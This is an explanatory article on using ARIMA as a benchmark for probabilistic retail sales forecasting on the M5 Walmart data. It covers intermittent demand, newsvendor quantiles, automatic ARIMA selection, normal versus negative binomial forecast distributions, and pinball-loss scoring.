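# ARIMA as a Benchmark for Probabilistic Retail Forecasting, and Why Simple Baselines Are Hard to Beat

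## Retail sales series and probabilistic forecasts

ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) is a linear statistical model that forecasts a series from its past values and past forecast errors. Researchers studying retail sales often use it as a baseline, or benchmark, meaning a simple method that needs little computation and that a more elaborate method has to beat to be worth using.

Retail sales are hard to forecast for one product, in one store, on one day. Many products sell nothing on most days, but the store still has to decide how many units to keep on the shelf. For that it needs a probabilistic forecast, which gives the range of possible sales and how likely each amount is, rather than a single number. ARIMA usually assumes normally distributed (bell-shaped) errors, which are a poor match for small whole numbers. Yet *M5 Competition Uncertainty* (Ziel, 2021) names ARIMA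 as the best of the benchmarks in a 2020 competition on Walmart's sales.

### The M5 data

That competition, the M5, is the fifth in a line of competitions that the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis and colleagues began in 1982. The University of Nicosia's *M5 competition* page gives its dates as 2 March to 30 June 2020 and describes two parallel tracks on the same data. In the Accuracy track, teams forecast one number per series for each of the next 28 days. In the Uncertainty track, they forecast the median and four prediction intervals.

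Walmart supplied the daily unit sales of 3,049 products (foods, household goods and hobby articles) in ten stores, four in California, three in Texas and three in Wisconsin. The sales cover 1,941 days, from 29 January 2011 to 22 May 2016, and the M5 organisers kept the following 28 days for the final test. The data described in *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) also include weekly prices, a calendar of holidays and sporting events, and the days on which each state allowed purchases under SNAP, the federal food aid for low-income families.

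There are 30,490 series, one for each product in each store. Summing these by product, department, category, store and state brings the total to 42,840 series on twelve levels of aggregation.

| Level | One series for each | Number of series |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whole dataset | 1 |
| 2 | State | 3 |
| 3 | Store | 10 |
| 4 | Category | 3 |
| 5 | Department | 7 |
| 6 | State and category | 9 |
| 7 | State and department | 21 |
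| 8 | Store and category | 30 |
| 9 | Store and department | 70 |
| 10 | Product | 3,049 |
| 11 | Product and state | 9,147 |
| 12 | Product and store | 30,490 |

Shops decide what to reorder at Level 12, the product-store level. *A white-boxed ISSM approach to estimate uncertainty distributions of Walmart sales* (de Rezende, Egert and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition entry built around this level for that reason. Series at this level are also the least like those that classical forecasting methods handle well. Total sales across ten stores move smoothly through the week and the year, while the sales of one hobby article in one store may run 0, 0, 1, 0, 2, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0.

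Researchers still use the M5 data as a standard test. *The cost of ensembling*, a study of retail forecasting models, uses it alongside weekly sales from a competition that began in October 2024.

### Zeros and spikes

About 60.1% of Walmart's daily sales figures at product-store level are zeros, according to *Combining Probabilistic Forecasts of Intermittent Demand* (2023), which starts each series at its first sale. Sales are similarly sparse at another retailer. *Comparative Analysis of Modern Machine Learning Models for Retail Sales Forecasting* (2025) covers hygiene products in 446 of its stores, and the 46,841 series average 492 days without a sale out of 727. Zeros are probably even more common in online shops. In *Scalable Probabilistic Forecasting in Retail with Gradient Boosted Trees*, Long, Bui and colleagues (2023) use data from the Indonesian platform Tokopedia and point out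 that an online seller can list many more slow-selling products than a physical store can.

A zero in the sales record can mean that nobody wanted the product that day or that the store did not carry it yet. It can also mean, as Ziel notes, that shoppers wanted the product but the shelf was empty or the product was in the wrong place. M5 helps show whether a store carried a product, since a missing weekly price means that the store did not sell it that week. *Feature-based intermittent demand forecast combinations*, a 2022 study, drops the zeros before the first sale because the data do not show whether the product was in the store. M5 has no similar marker for empty shelves, and de Rezende and colleagues omitted stock-outs from their model because they could not represent them properly with the data they had.

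The other big public dataset, sales from the grocery chain Corporación Favorita's stores in Ecuador, has the same gap. *When, Not How Much* (2026) notes that the file omits days without sales and doesn't record whether an item was in stock. Forecasts from such data predict sales, which can fall short of what customers would have bought. If a store often ran out of an item, its forecasts will be too low to meet demand, whatever the method.

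Holidays cause some spikes in retail sales, and in most chains promotions cause more. *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition* (Kolassa, 2021) plots two years of bottled water sales in one European store, where the promotions that sold the most were not the ones with the deepest price cuts. The M5 data come from Walmart, which relies on steady low prices and promotes little, so they contain fewer such spikes than most retailers would see.

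### Four classes of series

Forecasters sort these series with two measures, which Syntetos, Boylan and Croston (2005), in *On the categorization of demand patterns*, put together. The average inter-demand interval (ADI) tells how often the product sells:

$$ADI = \frac{\text{number of days}}{\text{number of days with a sale}}$$

The squared coefficient of variation (CV²) tells how much the amount varies on the days when it does sell:

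$$CV^2 = \left(\frac{\text{standard deviation of sales on days with a sale}}{\text{mean of sales on days with a sale}}\right)^2$$

The hobby article above sells on three days out of ten, so its ADI is 3.33. On those days it sells 1, 2 and 1 units, with a mean of 1.33 and a variance of 0.22, so CV² is 0.125. If the 2 were a 12, CV² would rise to about 1.23, but the ADI would stay the same.

The usual cut-offs are 1.32 for ADI and 0.49 for CV². An ADI of 1.32 corresponds to zeros on about 24% of days. The two cut-offs make four classes, and Theodorou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the representativeness of the M5 competition data*, counted them for three retailers:

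| Class | ADI | CV² | Walmart (M5) | Greek supermarket chain | Corporación Favorita |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermittent | 1.32 or more | below 0.49 | 73% | 30% | 25% |
| Lumpy | 1.32 or more | 0.49 or more | 17% | 42% | 31% |
| Smooth | below 1.32 | below 0.49 | 7% | 11% | 23% |
| Erratic | below 1.32 | 0.49 or more | 3% | 18% | 21% |

The word "intermittent" has two meanings in this literature. As a class name, it excludes lumpy series. In the looser and more common sense, it describes any series with many zeros interspersed with positive values, which includes about nine in ten M5 product-store series.

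Long and colleagues write the second formula with the mean and standard deviation of daily sales. If those include days with zero sales, the hobby article's CV² rises from 0.125 to 2.75 and the article counts as lumpy. Hardly any series would then count as intermittent, so the 73% figure makes sense only with the original definition.

Syntetos, Boylan and Croston derived the cut-offs to choose between two forecasting methods, a narrower purpose than their wide use suggests. The first was Croston's method, which averages the size of sales and the gap between them separately, then divides size by gap. The second was a version that Syntetos and Boylan had proposed to correct a bias in the first. The three calculated the expected squared error of both and found that the corrected version should have the lower error wherever ADI exceeds 1.32 or CV² exceeds 0.49. When they compared the corrected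 version with ordinary exponential smoothing (an average of past sales whose weights shrink with age), the ADI cut-off was 1.20. They checked the results on 3,000 series of monthly demand from the car industry. The value 1.32 marks no particular change in how a supermarket product sells, and Long and colleagues, who use neither method, keep the cut-offs because they are well established.

The other two retailers in the table do not share Walmart's mix, although De Rezende and colleagues call the M5 shares common in retail and cite Theodorou and colleagues for it. Some of the gap may come from the data, since the Greek series are at warehouse level. But Favorita's series are at product-store level like Walmart's, and they are spread far more evenly over the classes. Theodorou and colleagues conclude that M5 is representative because, in a comparison of 42 statistical features, its series covered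 the whole space that the three retailers' series occupy. Both findings can hold because M5 contains about every kind of series the others have, but in different proportions. An average result on M5 may therefore not carry over to a chain with a larger share of lumpy and erratic products.

### Why a store needs a quantile

Suppose a forecast for tomorrow gives a 60% chance of selling nothing, 20% of selling one unit, 10% of two, 6% of three, 3% of four and 1% of five. This list is a predictive distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible future value. Its mean is 0.75 units.

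Suppose each missed sale costs the store $4 in lost profit and annoyed customers, and each unit left on the shelf overnight costs 20 cents. The expected cost is $1.52 if the store stocks one unit (the mean rounded up), $0.88 if it stocks two, $0.66 for three and $0.69 for four. The best choice is therefore to stock three units, which is four times the mean.

A third unit has a 10% chance of selling, so stocking it saves 40 cents on average and costs 18 cents. A fourth has a 4% chance, so it would save 16 cents and cost just over 19. The store should therefore stock three units, the smallest number that covers tomorrow's sales with a probability of at least 4/(4 + 0.20), or 0.952. In general, the target probability is the cost of being one unit short divided by the sum of that cost and the cost of having one unit too many. Textbooks call this the newsvendor problem.

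The best stock level is the 0.952 quantile of the sales distribution, which is the smallest number of units such that sales stay at or below it with a probability of at least 0.952. Different costs lead to a different quantile of the same distribution. If the product were a fresh salad that the store threw away at night at a loss of $4, the target probability would be 0.5 and the best stock would be the median, which is zero here.

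The median of zero also causes a problem when single-number forecasts are scored by absolute error. Absolute error rewards forecasts of the median, so a forecast close to zero scores well on these series. Makridakis and colleagues therefore used squared errors in the Accuracy track.

Costs differ between products and change over time, so one quantile per product is rarely enough. Kolassa (2016), in *Evaluating Predictive Count Data Distributions in Retail Sales Forecasting*, argues that supply chains need whole predictive distributions. The M5 Uncertainty track approximated these with nine quantiles (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2021, *The M5 uncertainty competition*). They were the median and the endpoints of four central intervals: 50% (0.25 and 0.75), 67% (0.165 and 0.835), 95% (0.025 and 0.975) and 99% (0.005 and 0.995).

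Ziel distinguishes two ways of forecasting quantiles. A method can predict each quantile directly, which takes more computing for each additional quantile and can give inconsistent answers, such as a 0.975 quantile below the 0.835 quantile. Or it can predict a distribution and compute all the quantiles from it, as ARIMA does with the normal distribution. With a full distribution, the store can also work out the distribution of total sales over several days if it assumes that the days are independent.

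### Local models, global models and baselines

ARIMA is a local model, which means the forecaster fits it to one series at a time, and every product in every store gets its own coefficients. A global model has one set of parameters, estimated from many series together. Januschowski and colleagues (2022) point out in *Criteria for Classifying Forecasting Methods* that a global model need not use one product's sales to forecast another's. It can take in a single series at a time, as ARIMA does, and share only its parameters across series.

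A global method fits one function to all products, while a local method fits a separate function to each. Montero-Manso and Hyndman (2020) prove in *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series* that, under realistic assumptions, a global method can reproduce any forecasts that a local method can make. The shared function takes each product's own past as input, so two products with different pasts can still get different forecasts.

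The theorem concerns which forecasts are possible and gives little indication of which ones a forecaster can estimate from limited data. A local model of one M5 product has at most 1,941 daily figures to learn from, and most of them are typically zero. A global model can draw on all 30,490 series and can therefore be more complex. Local models are easier to run at scale because a retailer can fit them independently on many computers. Global models dominated the top of the M5, but the organisers concluded in *Predicting/hypothesizing the findings of the M5 competition* (2022) that simple local methods may still be competitive on very detailed data and in the tails of the distribution, where the upper quantiles lie.

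A forecast's error score means little until another method has been tested on the same series. An average error of half a unit a day would be excellent for a product that sells forty units a day but useless for one that sells none on most days. The choice of comparison method can also change the conclusion. In the M5 Accuracy track, 48.4% of the 5,507 teams beat the naive forecast, which repeats the last observed value, while 35.8% beat the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same day a week earlier. Only 7.5% beat the best benchmark, which applied exponential smoothing to each product-store series and summed the forecasts to get the higher levels.

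Kolassa treats the 7.5% as a rough prior probability that a new method will outperform a simple one. He acknowledges that many teams may have lost interest after a first attempt, which would make the figure too pessimistic for a serious project. But a retailer that compared its new system only with the naive forecast could easily have paid for something worse than exponential smoothing.

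## How an ARIMA model produces sales quantiles

An ARIMA model first forecasts a product's expected sales for each coming day. The forecaster then places a normal distribution around each forecast, estimates the distribution's width from the model's past errors, and takes the quantiles from it. On product-store series, most of the forecast's problems come from assuming a normal distribution.

### The three parts of the equation

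Autoregression, the AR in the name, predicts a day's sales from the sales of earlier days. With one earlier day the formula is

$$y_t = c + \phi\, y_{t-1} + e_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the number of units sold on day $t$, and $c$ and $\phi$ are constants that the software estimates from the series. The error $e_t$ is the part of the day's sales that the rest of the formula does not account for. Suppose $c$ is 0.7 and $\phi$ is 0.3. After a day with four sales, the forecast for the next day is 0.7 + 0.3 × 4, or 1.9. For the day after that, the 1.9 replaces the sales figure, which is not yet known, and the forecast is 0.7 + 0.3 × 1.9, or 1.27. Further ahead, the forecasts approach 1.0, the long-run mean of this model.

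Forecasts from a formula like this always return to the same mean, which is wrong for a product that has slowly become more popular. Differencing handles this drift by replacing each day's sales with the change from the day before, so that 3, 5, 6, 6 becomes 2, 1, 0. The model forecasts the changes, and the forecaster adds them to the last observed value. The I in ARIMA stands for "integrated", which refers to this adding up.

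The moving average part, MA, corrects for recent errors. If yesterday's forecast was two units too low and the coefficient on that error is 0.2, today's forecast goes up by 0.4 units. Despite its name, it takes a weighted sum of past errors, not an average of past sales.

The textbook section *8.5 Non-seasonal ARIMA models* writes the three parts together as

$$y'_t = c + \phi_1 y'_{t-1} + \dots + \phi_p y'_{t-p} + \theta_1 e_{t-1} + \dots + \theta_q e_{t-q} + e_t$$

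where $y'_t$ is the series after differencing. The model's orders are $p$, the number of past values, $d$, the number of times the forecaster differences the series, and $q$, the number of past errors. ARIMA(1,0,0) is the formula with 0.7 and 0.3 above.

Some much simpler methods are special cases of ARIMA. ARIMA(0,0,0) with a constant forecasts the average of all past sales and treats the days as independent draws, so it is a static baseline with a normal distribution. ARIMA(0,1,0) without a constant gives the naive forecast.

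### Adding the days of the week

Most stores have a weekly rhythm, and a seasonal ARIMA model adds terms that look back by whole weeks. The notation is ARIMA$(p,d,q)(P,D,Q)_m$, where $m$ is the length of the cycle, seven for daily sales with a weekly pattern. $P$, $D$ and $Q$ do the same jobs as the lower-case orders at steps of $m$ days. Hyndman and Khandakar (2008), in *Automatic Time Series Forecasting*, write the model compactly with a backshift operator $B$, which moves a series back one day, so that $By_t = y_{t-1}$ and $B^7y_t = y_{t-7}$:

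$$\Phi(B^m)\,\phi(B)\,(1-B^m)^D(1-B)^d\, y_t = c + \Theta(B^m)\,\theta(B)\,e_t$$

Each Greek letter stands for a polynomial that holds the coefficients. The notation hides some products, which a small case brings out. ARIMA(1,0,0)(1,0,0)$_7$ multiplies out to

$$y_t = c + \phi\, y_{t-1} + \Phi\, y_{t-7} - \phi\Phi\, y_{t-8} + e_t$$

Saturday's forecast uses Friday's sales and last Saturday's sales. It subtracts some carry-over from the previous Friday because last Saturday's sales already include it. With weekly differencing alone, ARIMA(0,0,0)(0,1,0)$_7$, the model becomes the seasonal naive forecast.

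These equations don't include prices, promotions or holidays. Software can add such variables as a regression, but a baseline ARIMA model usually uses only past sales. *Combining Probabilistic Forecasts of Intermittent Demand* used ARIMA this way, while two machine learning methods in the same study also used price and calendar data.

### Letting software choose the orders

Statisticians used to choose the six orders by inspecting plots of each series, which is impractical for 30,490 product-store series. Most ARIMA benchmarks therefore use an automatic procedure, `auto.arima` in the R package `forecast`. Hyndman and Khandakar designed it for businesses that need forecasts for a thousand or more product lines and may have nobody trained to make them.

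The procedure begins by choosing how many times to difference the series. For series without a seasonal cycle, it applies the KPSS test, whose null hypothesis is that the series has no unit root, meaning that shocks to its level fade over time. If the test rejects this hypothesis, the procedure differences the series and tests again, stopping at the first result that is not significant. For seasonal series, it first uses a version of the Canova-Hansen test to determine whether the seasonal pattern changes enough over time to call for seasonal differencing.

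Many unit-root tests start from the opposite hypothesis, that a unit root exists. Hyndman and Khandakar rejected these tests because they lead to more differencing. Needless differencing harms forecasts and widens the prediction intervals, and the widening can be large on sales data.

With $d$ and $D$ fixed, the procedure compares models by Akaike's information criterion (AIC), where lower is better:

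$$AIC = -2\log(L) + 2(p+q+P+Q+k)$$

$L$ is the likelihood, which measures how probable the observed data are under the fitted model, and $k$ is 1 if the model has a constant and 0 if not. An extra coefficient improves the criterion only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than one. The criterion can only compare models with the same differencing, because differencing changes the data used to compute the likelihood.

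According to the textbook section *8.7 ARIMA modelling in R*, the current default criterion for choosing a model is AICc, which adds a correction to AIC for short series. For a model with five parameters and the full 1,941 days of M5 data, the usual correction is about 0.03, so AIC and AICc will rarely choose different models.

If $p$ and $q$ run only up to 3 and $P$ and $Q$ only up to 1, there are 480 possible models, counting the choices of differencing. Fitting all of them to every M5 product-store series would take 14.6 million fits. The procedure instead fits four starting models, the most complex of which has $p = q = 2$ and $P = Q = 1$, and keeps the one with the lowest AIC. It then tries up to seventeen neighbours of that model, each made by changing an order by one or by adding or dropping the constant. Whenever a neighbour has a lower AIC, the search moves to that model and tries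 its neighbours. By default $p$ and $q$ cannot exceed 5, and $P$ and $Q$ cannot exceed 2. The search ends when no neighbour is better, so the chosen model may not have the lowest AIC of all possible models. One of the starting models has no autoregressive or moving average terms, so the search always returns a model, even for a product that hardly ever sells.

The likelihood in this procedure assumes normal errors, which is false for a series of zeros and ones. But maximising a normal likelihood is nearly the same as minimising the sum of squared one-step errors, and expected squared error is lowest when the forecast is the mean, whatever the distribution of sales. The choice of model is therefore reasonable for forecasting the mean, even where the distribution around that mean is wrong.

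### Why ARIMA and exponential smoothing often agree

Simple exponential smoothing keeps a running level $L_t$, which is also its forecast for every future day. After each day it moves the level by a fraction $\alpha$ of the latest error:

$$L_t = L_{t-1} + \alpha\, e_t, \qquad e_t = y_t - L_{t-1}$$

ARIMA(0,1,1) without a constant has the equation $y_t = y_{t-1} + e_t + \theta e_{t-1}$, so its forecast for day $t+1$ is $y_t + \theta e_t$. Set $\theta = \alpha - 1$, and this becomes $y_t - e_t + \alpha e_t$. Since $y_t - e_t$ is just $L_{t-1}$, the result is the smoothing formula. (Some software puts a minus sign in front of the moving average term, which is why SAS's *Forecasting Process Details* gives the same equivalence as $\theta = 1 - \alpha$.)

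A hobby article sold 0, 0, 1, 0, 2, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 over ten days. With a starting level of 0.4 and $\alpha$ of 0.1, the level rises to 0.52 after the day with two sales and falls to 0.43 by the end of day nine. The article does not sell on day ten, so the error is −0.43 and the smoothing formula gives 0.43 − 0.043 = 0.39. The ARIMA formula with $\theta = -0.9$ gives the same result, 0 + 0.9 × 0.43 = 0.39.

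The overlap between ARIMA and exponential smoothing is especially large for products with many zeros. Exponential smoothing (ETS, for error, trend and seasonality) is also a family of models, and some of them have multiplicative errors, which grow in proportion to the level. Hyndman and Khandakar warn that these models are numerically unstable when the data contain zeros, which leaves six purely additive models. *8.10 ARIMA vs ETS*, a section of an OTexts online textbook, gives an ARIMA equivalent for each. So for a product that sells nothing on most days, every usable exponential smoothing model is an ARIMA model with restricted coefficients.

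The two automatic procedures can still choose different models. All the exponential smoothing models involve differencing, while `auto.arima` can often choose a model that returns to a fixed mean. Conversely, additive smoothing with a weekly pattern corresponds to ARIMA(0,1,7)(0,1,0)$_7$, which `auto.arima` cannot select by default because it limits $q$ to 5.

ARIMA's larger choice of models has not made it reliably better than exponential smoothing. In the M3 competition, a predecessor of the M5 with 3,003 series, exponential smoothing did better on the seasonal data and ARIMA on the annual data. Hyndman has speculated that having more models to choose from adds uncertainty. Forecasters cannot use the AICc to choose between the two families, because the families compute the likelihood in different ways, so they have to compare forecasts on data that neither model was fitted to. OTexts does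 this for Australian cement production. ARIMA fitted the twenty years of training data slightly better, but exponential smoothing forecast the following years better, with a root mean squared error of 0.184 against ARIMA's 0.200. This is only one series, but for any series, a better fit to the training data does not guarantee better forecasts.

### How the range widens with the horizon

To get a quantile for $h$ days ahead, the forecaster takes the expected sales $\hat{y}_h$ and adds a multiple of the standard deviation of the forecast error:

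$$\hat{q}_h(\tau) = \hat{y}_h + z_\tau\,\sigma_h$$

The multiplier $z_\tau$ comes from the standard normal distribution. It is 0 for the median, 0.674 for the 0.75 quantile, 0.974 for 0.835, 1.960 for 0.975 and 2.576 for 0.995. The lower quantiles use the same numbers with a minus sign.

For one day ahead, $\sigma_1$ is the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the model's errors. Further ahead, the errors of the days in between also matter, by an amount that depends on the model:

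$$\sigma_h^2 = \sigma^2\left(1 + \psi_1^2 + \psi_2^2 + \dots + \psi_{h-1}^2\right)$$

The weight $\psi_j$ is the share of a one-unit surprise today that remains in sales $j$ days later. In ARIMA(1,0,0) it is $\phi^j$, which shrinks quickly, so the variance levels off. In a random walk, ARIMA(0,1,0), every surprise persists in full, and the variance after $h$ days is $h\sigma^2$. ARIMA(0,1,1) lies between the two. Lecture notes from the University of Leicester give sales $h$ days ahead as a sum in which each intermediate error has weight $1-\theta$ when the moving-average term has a minus sign. This weight equals $\alpha$, so the variance is $\sigma^2(1 + (h-1)\alpha^2)$.

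The table gives the 0.975 quantile under each model for a product with expected sales of one unit a day at every horizon and an error standard deviation of 1.5.

| Model | 1 day ahead | 7 days ahead | 28 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA(1,0,0), $\phi$ = 0.3 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| ARIMA(0,1,1), $\alpha$ = 0.1 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| ARIMA(0,1,0) | 3.9 | 8.8 | 16.6 |

The intervals from two of the models barely widen over the M5's 28-day horizon, because a sale on one day has little effect on the level a month later. The random walk, however, produces an upper quantile of nearly 17 for a product that sells one unit a day. Nosedal (2019), in *Univariate ARIMA Forecasts (Theory)*, remarks that such intervals are too wide to be meaningful after two or three steps. Their width is the practical reason to be cautious about differencing, and to include a moving average term where differencing is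 necessary.

Intervals from the formula are more often too narrow than too wide. The textbook section *8.8 Forecasting* explains that the calculation covers variation in the errors but not uncertainty in the coefficients or the choice of orders, and that it assumes past patterns will continue. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, likewise found that intervals are generally too narrow, because models tend to forecast new data worse than they fit old data.

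### The set-up of the M5 benchmark

The M5 organisers used this method for both their ARIMA and exponential smoothing benchmarks. For each series, they got a point forecast from the R `forecast` package and built a normal distribution from that forecast and the forecast errors.

At product-store level, the lower quantiles from this method are often negative. *Combining Probabilistic Forecasts of Intermittent Demand*, which reused the M5 settings, therefore truncated the distributions, treating all probability below zero as the probability of zero sales. It then computed 99 quantiles, rounded them to whole numbers and used the frequency of each number among them as its probability.

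Kolassa writes that calculating quantiles as a mean plus or minus a multiple of a standard deviation "does not even make sense" for counts, because the results can be fractional or negative. He does acknowledge one convenience, which is that sums of jointly normal variables are normal. A forecaster with normal forecasts for single products and estimates of how their sales move together can therefore easily derive quantiles for a department or a whole store.

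At those higher levels, the normal distribution also fits sales better. If 400 products each have mean sales of 1 with a variance of 2.25, and their sales are independent, the total has a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 30. Its distribution is close to normal, and a total below zero is practically impossible. Sales of real products tend to rise and fall on the same days, so the true spread is wider, but zeros are still no longer a problem.

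### One product, two distributions

Suppose an ARIMA model's forecast for one product's sales tomorrow has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2.25. The table lists the nine quantiles of the M5 Uncertainty track for a normal distribution and a negative binomial distribution, both with this mean and variance. The negative binomial gives probability only to whole numbers from zero upwards, and it allows overdispersion, a variance larger than the mean.

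| Probability | Normal | Negative binomial |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | −2.86 | 0 |
| 0.025 | −1.94 | 0 |
| 0.165 | −0.46 | 0 |
| 0.25 | −0.01 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 2.01 | 1 |
| 0.835 | 2.46 | 2 |
| 0.975 | 3.94 | 5 |
| 0.995 | 4.86 | 8 |

Four of the nine normal quantiles are negative, and about 25% of the normal distribution's probability lies below zero. Truncation sets those four quantiles to zero, which matches the negative binomial quantiles at the same probabilities, and leaves the other five unchanged. It also raises the distribution's mean from 1 to 1.23, so the mean no longer equals the model's point forecast.

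The remaining errors are that the normal distribution's quantiles are too high from the median to the 0.835 level and too low at 0.975 and 0.995. Rounding the distribution to whole numbers, with everything below 0.5 counted as zero, shows how much probability it assigns to each sales count.

| Units sold | Normal, rounded | Negative binomial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 52% |
| 1 | 26% | 23% |
| 2 | 21% | 12% |
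| 3 | 11% | 6% |
| 4 | 4% | 3% |
| 5 or more | 1% | 4% |

The normal distribution has no lump of probability at zero, so it spreads much of the probability that belongs there over sales of two and three units. It is also symmetric, whereas sales that cannot fall below zero but sometimes reach six or eight units are skewed.

For a store, the normal distribution's thin upper tail matters most. Suppose the negative binomial is the true distribution and a store uses the normal 0.995 quantile, 4.86, as its stock level. If it rounds down to four units, it will run short on about one day in 27 instead of one in 200. Rounding up to five reduces this to one day in 50, which is still four times the intended rate.

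*Combining Probabilistic Forecasts of Intermittent Demand* found part of this pattern in real sales. It checked where actual sales fell within the forecast distributions for 28,903 M5 product-store series and found that both ARIMA and exponential smoothing put too little probability on low sales and too much on high ones. The example has the same shift from zero towards two and three units. Its shortage of probability at five units and above affects only a few per cent of days, so a chart of all the days together can easily hide it.

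### One width for quiet and busy periods

The normal distribution in the example at least had the right variance, but over a product's whole history it often will not, because ARIMA assumes that the errors have constant variance. Hyndman and Khandakar note that this assumption is not always appropriate, and for visitor numbers to Australia they modelled the logarithm instead. A store cannot do this with one product's daily sales if some days have no sales, because zero has no logarithm.

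The variance of counts usually rises with their mean. In the negative binomial example, the variance equals the mean plus the mean squared divided by 0.8. Suppose expected sales rise from one unit a day to three. If this relation holds, the variance rises from 2.25 to 14.25 and the 0.975 quantile from 5 to 13. An ARIMA model that tracks the new mean but keeps the old error standard deviation of 1.5 gives a 0.975 quantile of only 5.9. If expected sales drop to 0.2 a day, the negative binomial quantile falls to 2 and the ARIMA quantile to 3.1. In practice, the software estimates one standard deviation from the quiet and busy periods together, so the forecast range tends to be too wide in quiet months and too narrow in busy ones.

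Bootstrapping can remove the assumption of normal errors. The forecaster draws errors at random from the model's past errors, adds them to the forecast many times and takes the quantiles of the results. In the textbook section *3.5 Prediction intervals*, bootstrapped intervals for a stock index hardly differ from the normal ones. The difference would be larger on sales data, because a slow-selling product's past errors are lopsided and the resampled errors would be too. But the quantiles would still be fractions, some could still be negative, and errors from quiet months would still be mixed with those from busy ones.

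ARIMA's forecast of the mean does not depend on the shape of the distribution around it. If a product's expected sales are 0.6 units on a Tuesday and 1.9 on a Saturday, a seasonal ARIMA model with an error standard deviation of 1.5 gives 0.975 quantiles of 3.5 and 4.8. When the product becomes more popular, both quantiles rise within weeks. A negative binomial distribution fitted once to the whole sales history has the right shape, but its quantile stays the same across weekdays and after a slump. Kolassa suggests that following these movements may matter more than treating sales as counts. A model can do both if it lets the mean of a count distribution move with recent sales, but it then loses ARIMA's ready-made formulas for the forecast range.

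## How quantile forecasts are scored

ARIMA and a negative binomial distribution fitted once have opposite faults. To find out which matters more on real sales, a forecaster needs a score that penalises both. The usual choice is the pinball loss, which measures the error of one quantile forecast on one day. The M5 organisers based the Uncertainty track's score on it.

### Pinball loss

If a product sells $y$ units on a day and the forecast of its $\tau$ quantile was $q$, the loss is

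$$\rho_\tau(y,q) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y \ge q \\ (1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y < q \end{cases}$$

At the 0.975 level, a forecast of five units has a loss of 0.975 × 3, or 2.925, if the product sells eight, and 0.025 × 3, or 0.075, if it sells two. The loss for an underestimate is 39 times the loss for an overestimate of the same size, which suits a quantile that sales should rarely exceed. At the 0.5 level, the loss is half the absolute error in either direction.

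Pinball loss is also proportional to a stocking cost. In the newsvendor example, the store's daily cost is $4.20 times the pinball loss at the 0.952 level, with the stock level as the forecast.

The true quantile has the lowest expected loss. Write $F(q)$ for the probability that sales are $q$ or less, and suppose the forecaster raises the forecast from $q$ units to $q+1$. On days with sales of $q$ or less, the loss goes up by $1-\tau$. On all other days it goes down by $\tau$. The expected change is

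$$(1-\tau)\,F(q) - \tau\,\bigl(1-F(q)\bigr) = F(q) - \tau$$

Raising the forecast therefore lowers the expected loss as long as $F(q)$ is below $\tau$. The forecaster should stop at the smallest number of units for which $F(q)$ is at least $\tau$, which is by definition the $\tau$ quantile.

The negative binomial distribution from the ARIMA example, with a mean of 1 and a variance of 2.25, has $F(4)$ = 0.963 and $F(5)$ = 0.980. At the 0.975 level, raising the forecast from four units to five changes the expected loss by 0.963 − 0.975, or −0.012, and raising it from five to six adds 0.005. The expected loss is 0.155 at four units, 0.143 at five and 0.149 at six.

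*Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani, 2025) defines a scoring rule as proper if no forecast has a lower expected loss than the true distribution, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a strictly higher expected loss. Coverage alone does not favor the true distribution in this way, because a forecaster could give an absurdly wide interval on 95% of days and a useless one on the rest, and the intervals would still contain the sales 95% of the time.

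Pinball loss at a single level is proper but not strictly proper, because it depends on only one quantile of the forecast. The same is true of an average over nine levels, since two distributions with the same nine quantiles get the same score. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) uses the whole distribution:

$$CRPS(F,y) = \int \bigl(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{x \ge y\}\bigr)^2 dx = 2\int_0^1 \rho_\tau(y, q_\tau)\, d\tau$$

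The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{x \ge y\}$ is 1 when $x$ is at least the actual sales $y$ and 0 otherwise. The CRPS equals twice the pinball loss averaged over all quantile levels between 0 and 1. It is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean.

### Building the M5 score

The M5 score is the weighted scaled pinball loss, or WSPL. Nasios and Vogklis (2023), in *Blending gradient boosted trees and neural networks for point and probabilistic forecasting*, whose entry won a prize in the Uncertainty track, give the formula in two parts. The first is the scaled pinball loss of one series at one level:

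$$SPL(\tau) = \frac{\frac{1}{28}\sum_{t=n+1}^{n+28} \rho_\tau\bigl(y_t, q_t(\tau)\bigr)}{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{t=2}^{n} |y_t - y_{t-1}|}$$

The numerator is the average loss over the 28 test days, so a miss on day 28 counts as much as a miss on day 1. The denominator is the average absolute day-to-day change over the $n$ days of past sales. For a hobby article that sold 0, 0, 1, 0, 2, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, the nine changes add up to 8, so the denominator is 8/9, or about 0.89.

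Dividing the loss by the naive forecast's average absolute error on past data keeps a store that sells thousands of units a day from outweighing individual products. A scaled loss of 0.5 at the median level means that the median forecasts missed by as much, on average, as the naive forecast did in the past. Series with a strong weekly pattern change a lot from day to day, so any method that captures the pattern tends to get lower scaled losses on them.

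The second part averages over the track's nine quantile levels $\tau_j$, from 0.005 to 0.995, and then sums over the 42,840 series:

$$WSPL = \sum_{i=1}^{42{,}840} w_i \cdot \frac{1}{9}\sum_{j=1}^{9} SPL_i(\tau_j)$$

The weight $w_i$ is the series' share of Walmart's dollar sales (units times price) in the last 28 days before the test period, divided by twelve. The division is by twelve because there are twelve levels of aggregation, which count equally and each add up to the same total sales. *M5 Forecasting* (2024), a course handout from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, restates the organisers' reason for using dollar sales, which was that they are a good proxy for a series' value to the company.

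De Rezende and colleagues' scores for their own entry fit this rule. The twelve level scores range from 0.081 for total sales to 0.304 for products summed over all stores, and their plain average equals the overall score of 0.162.

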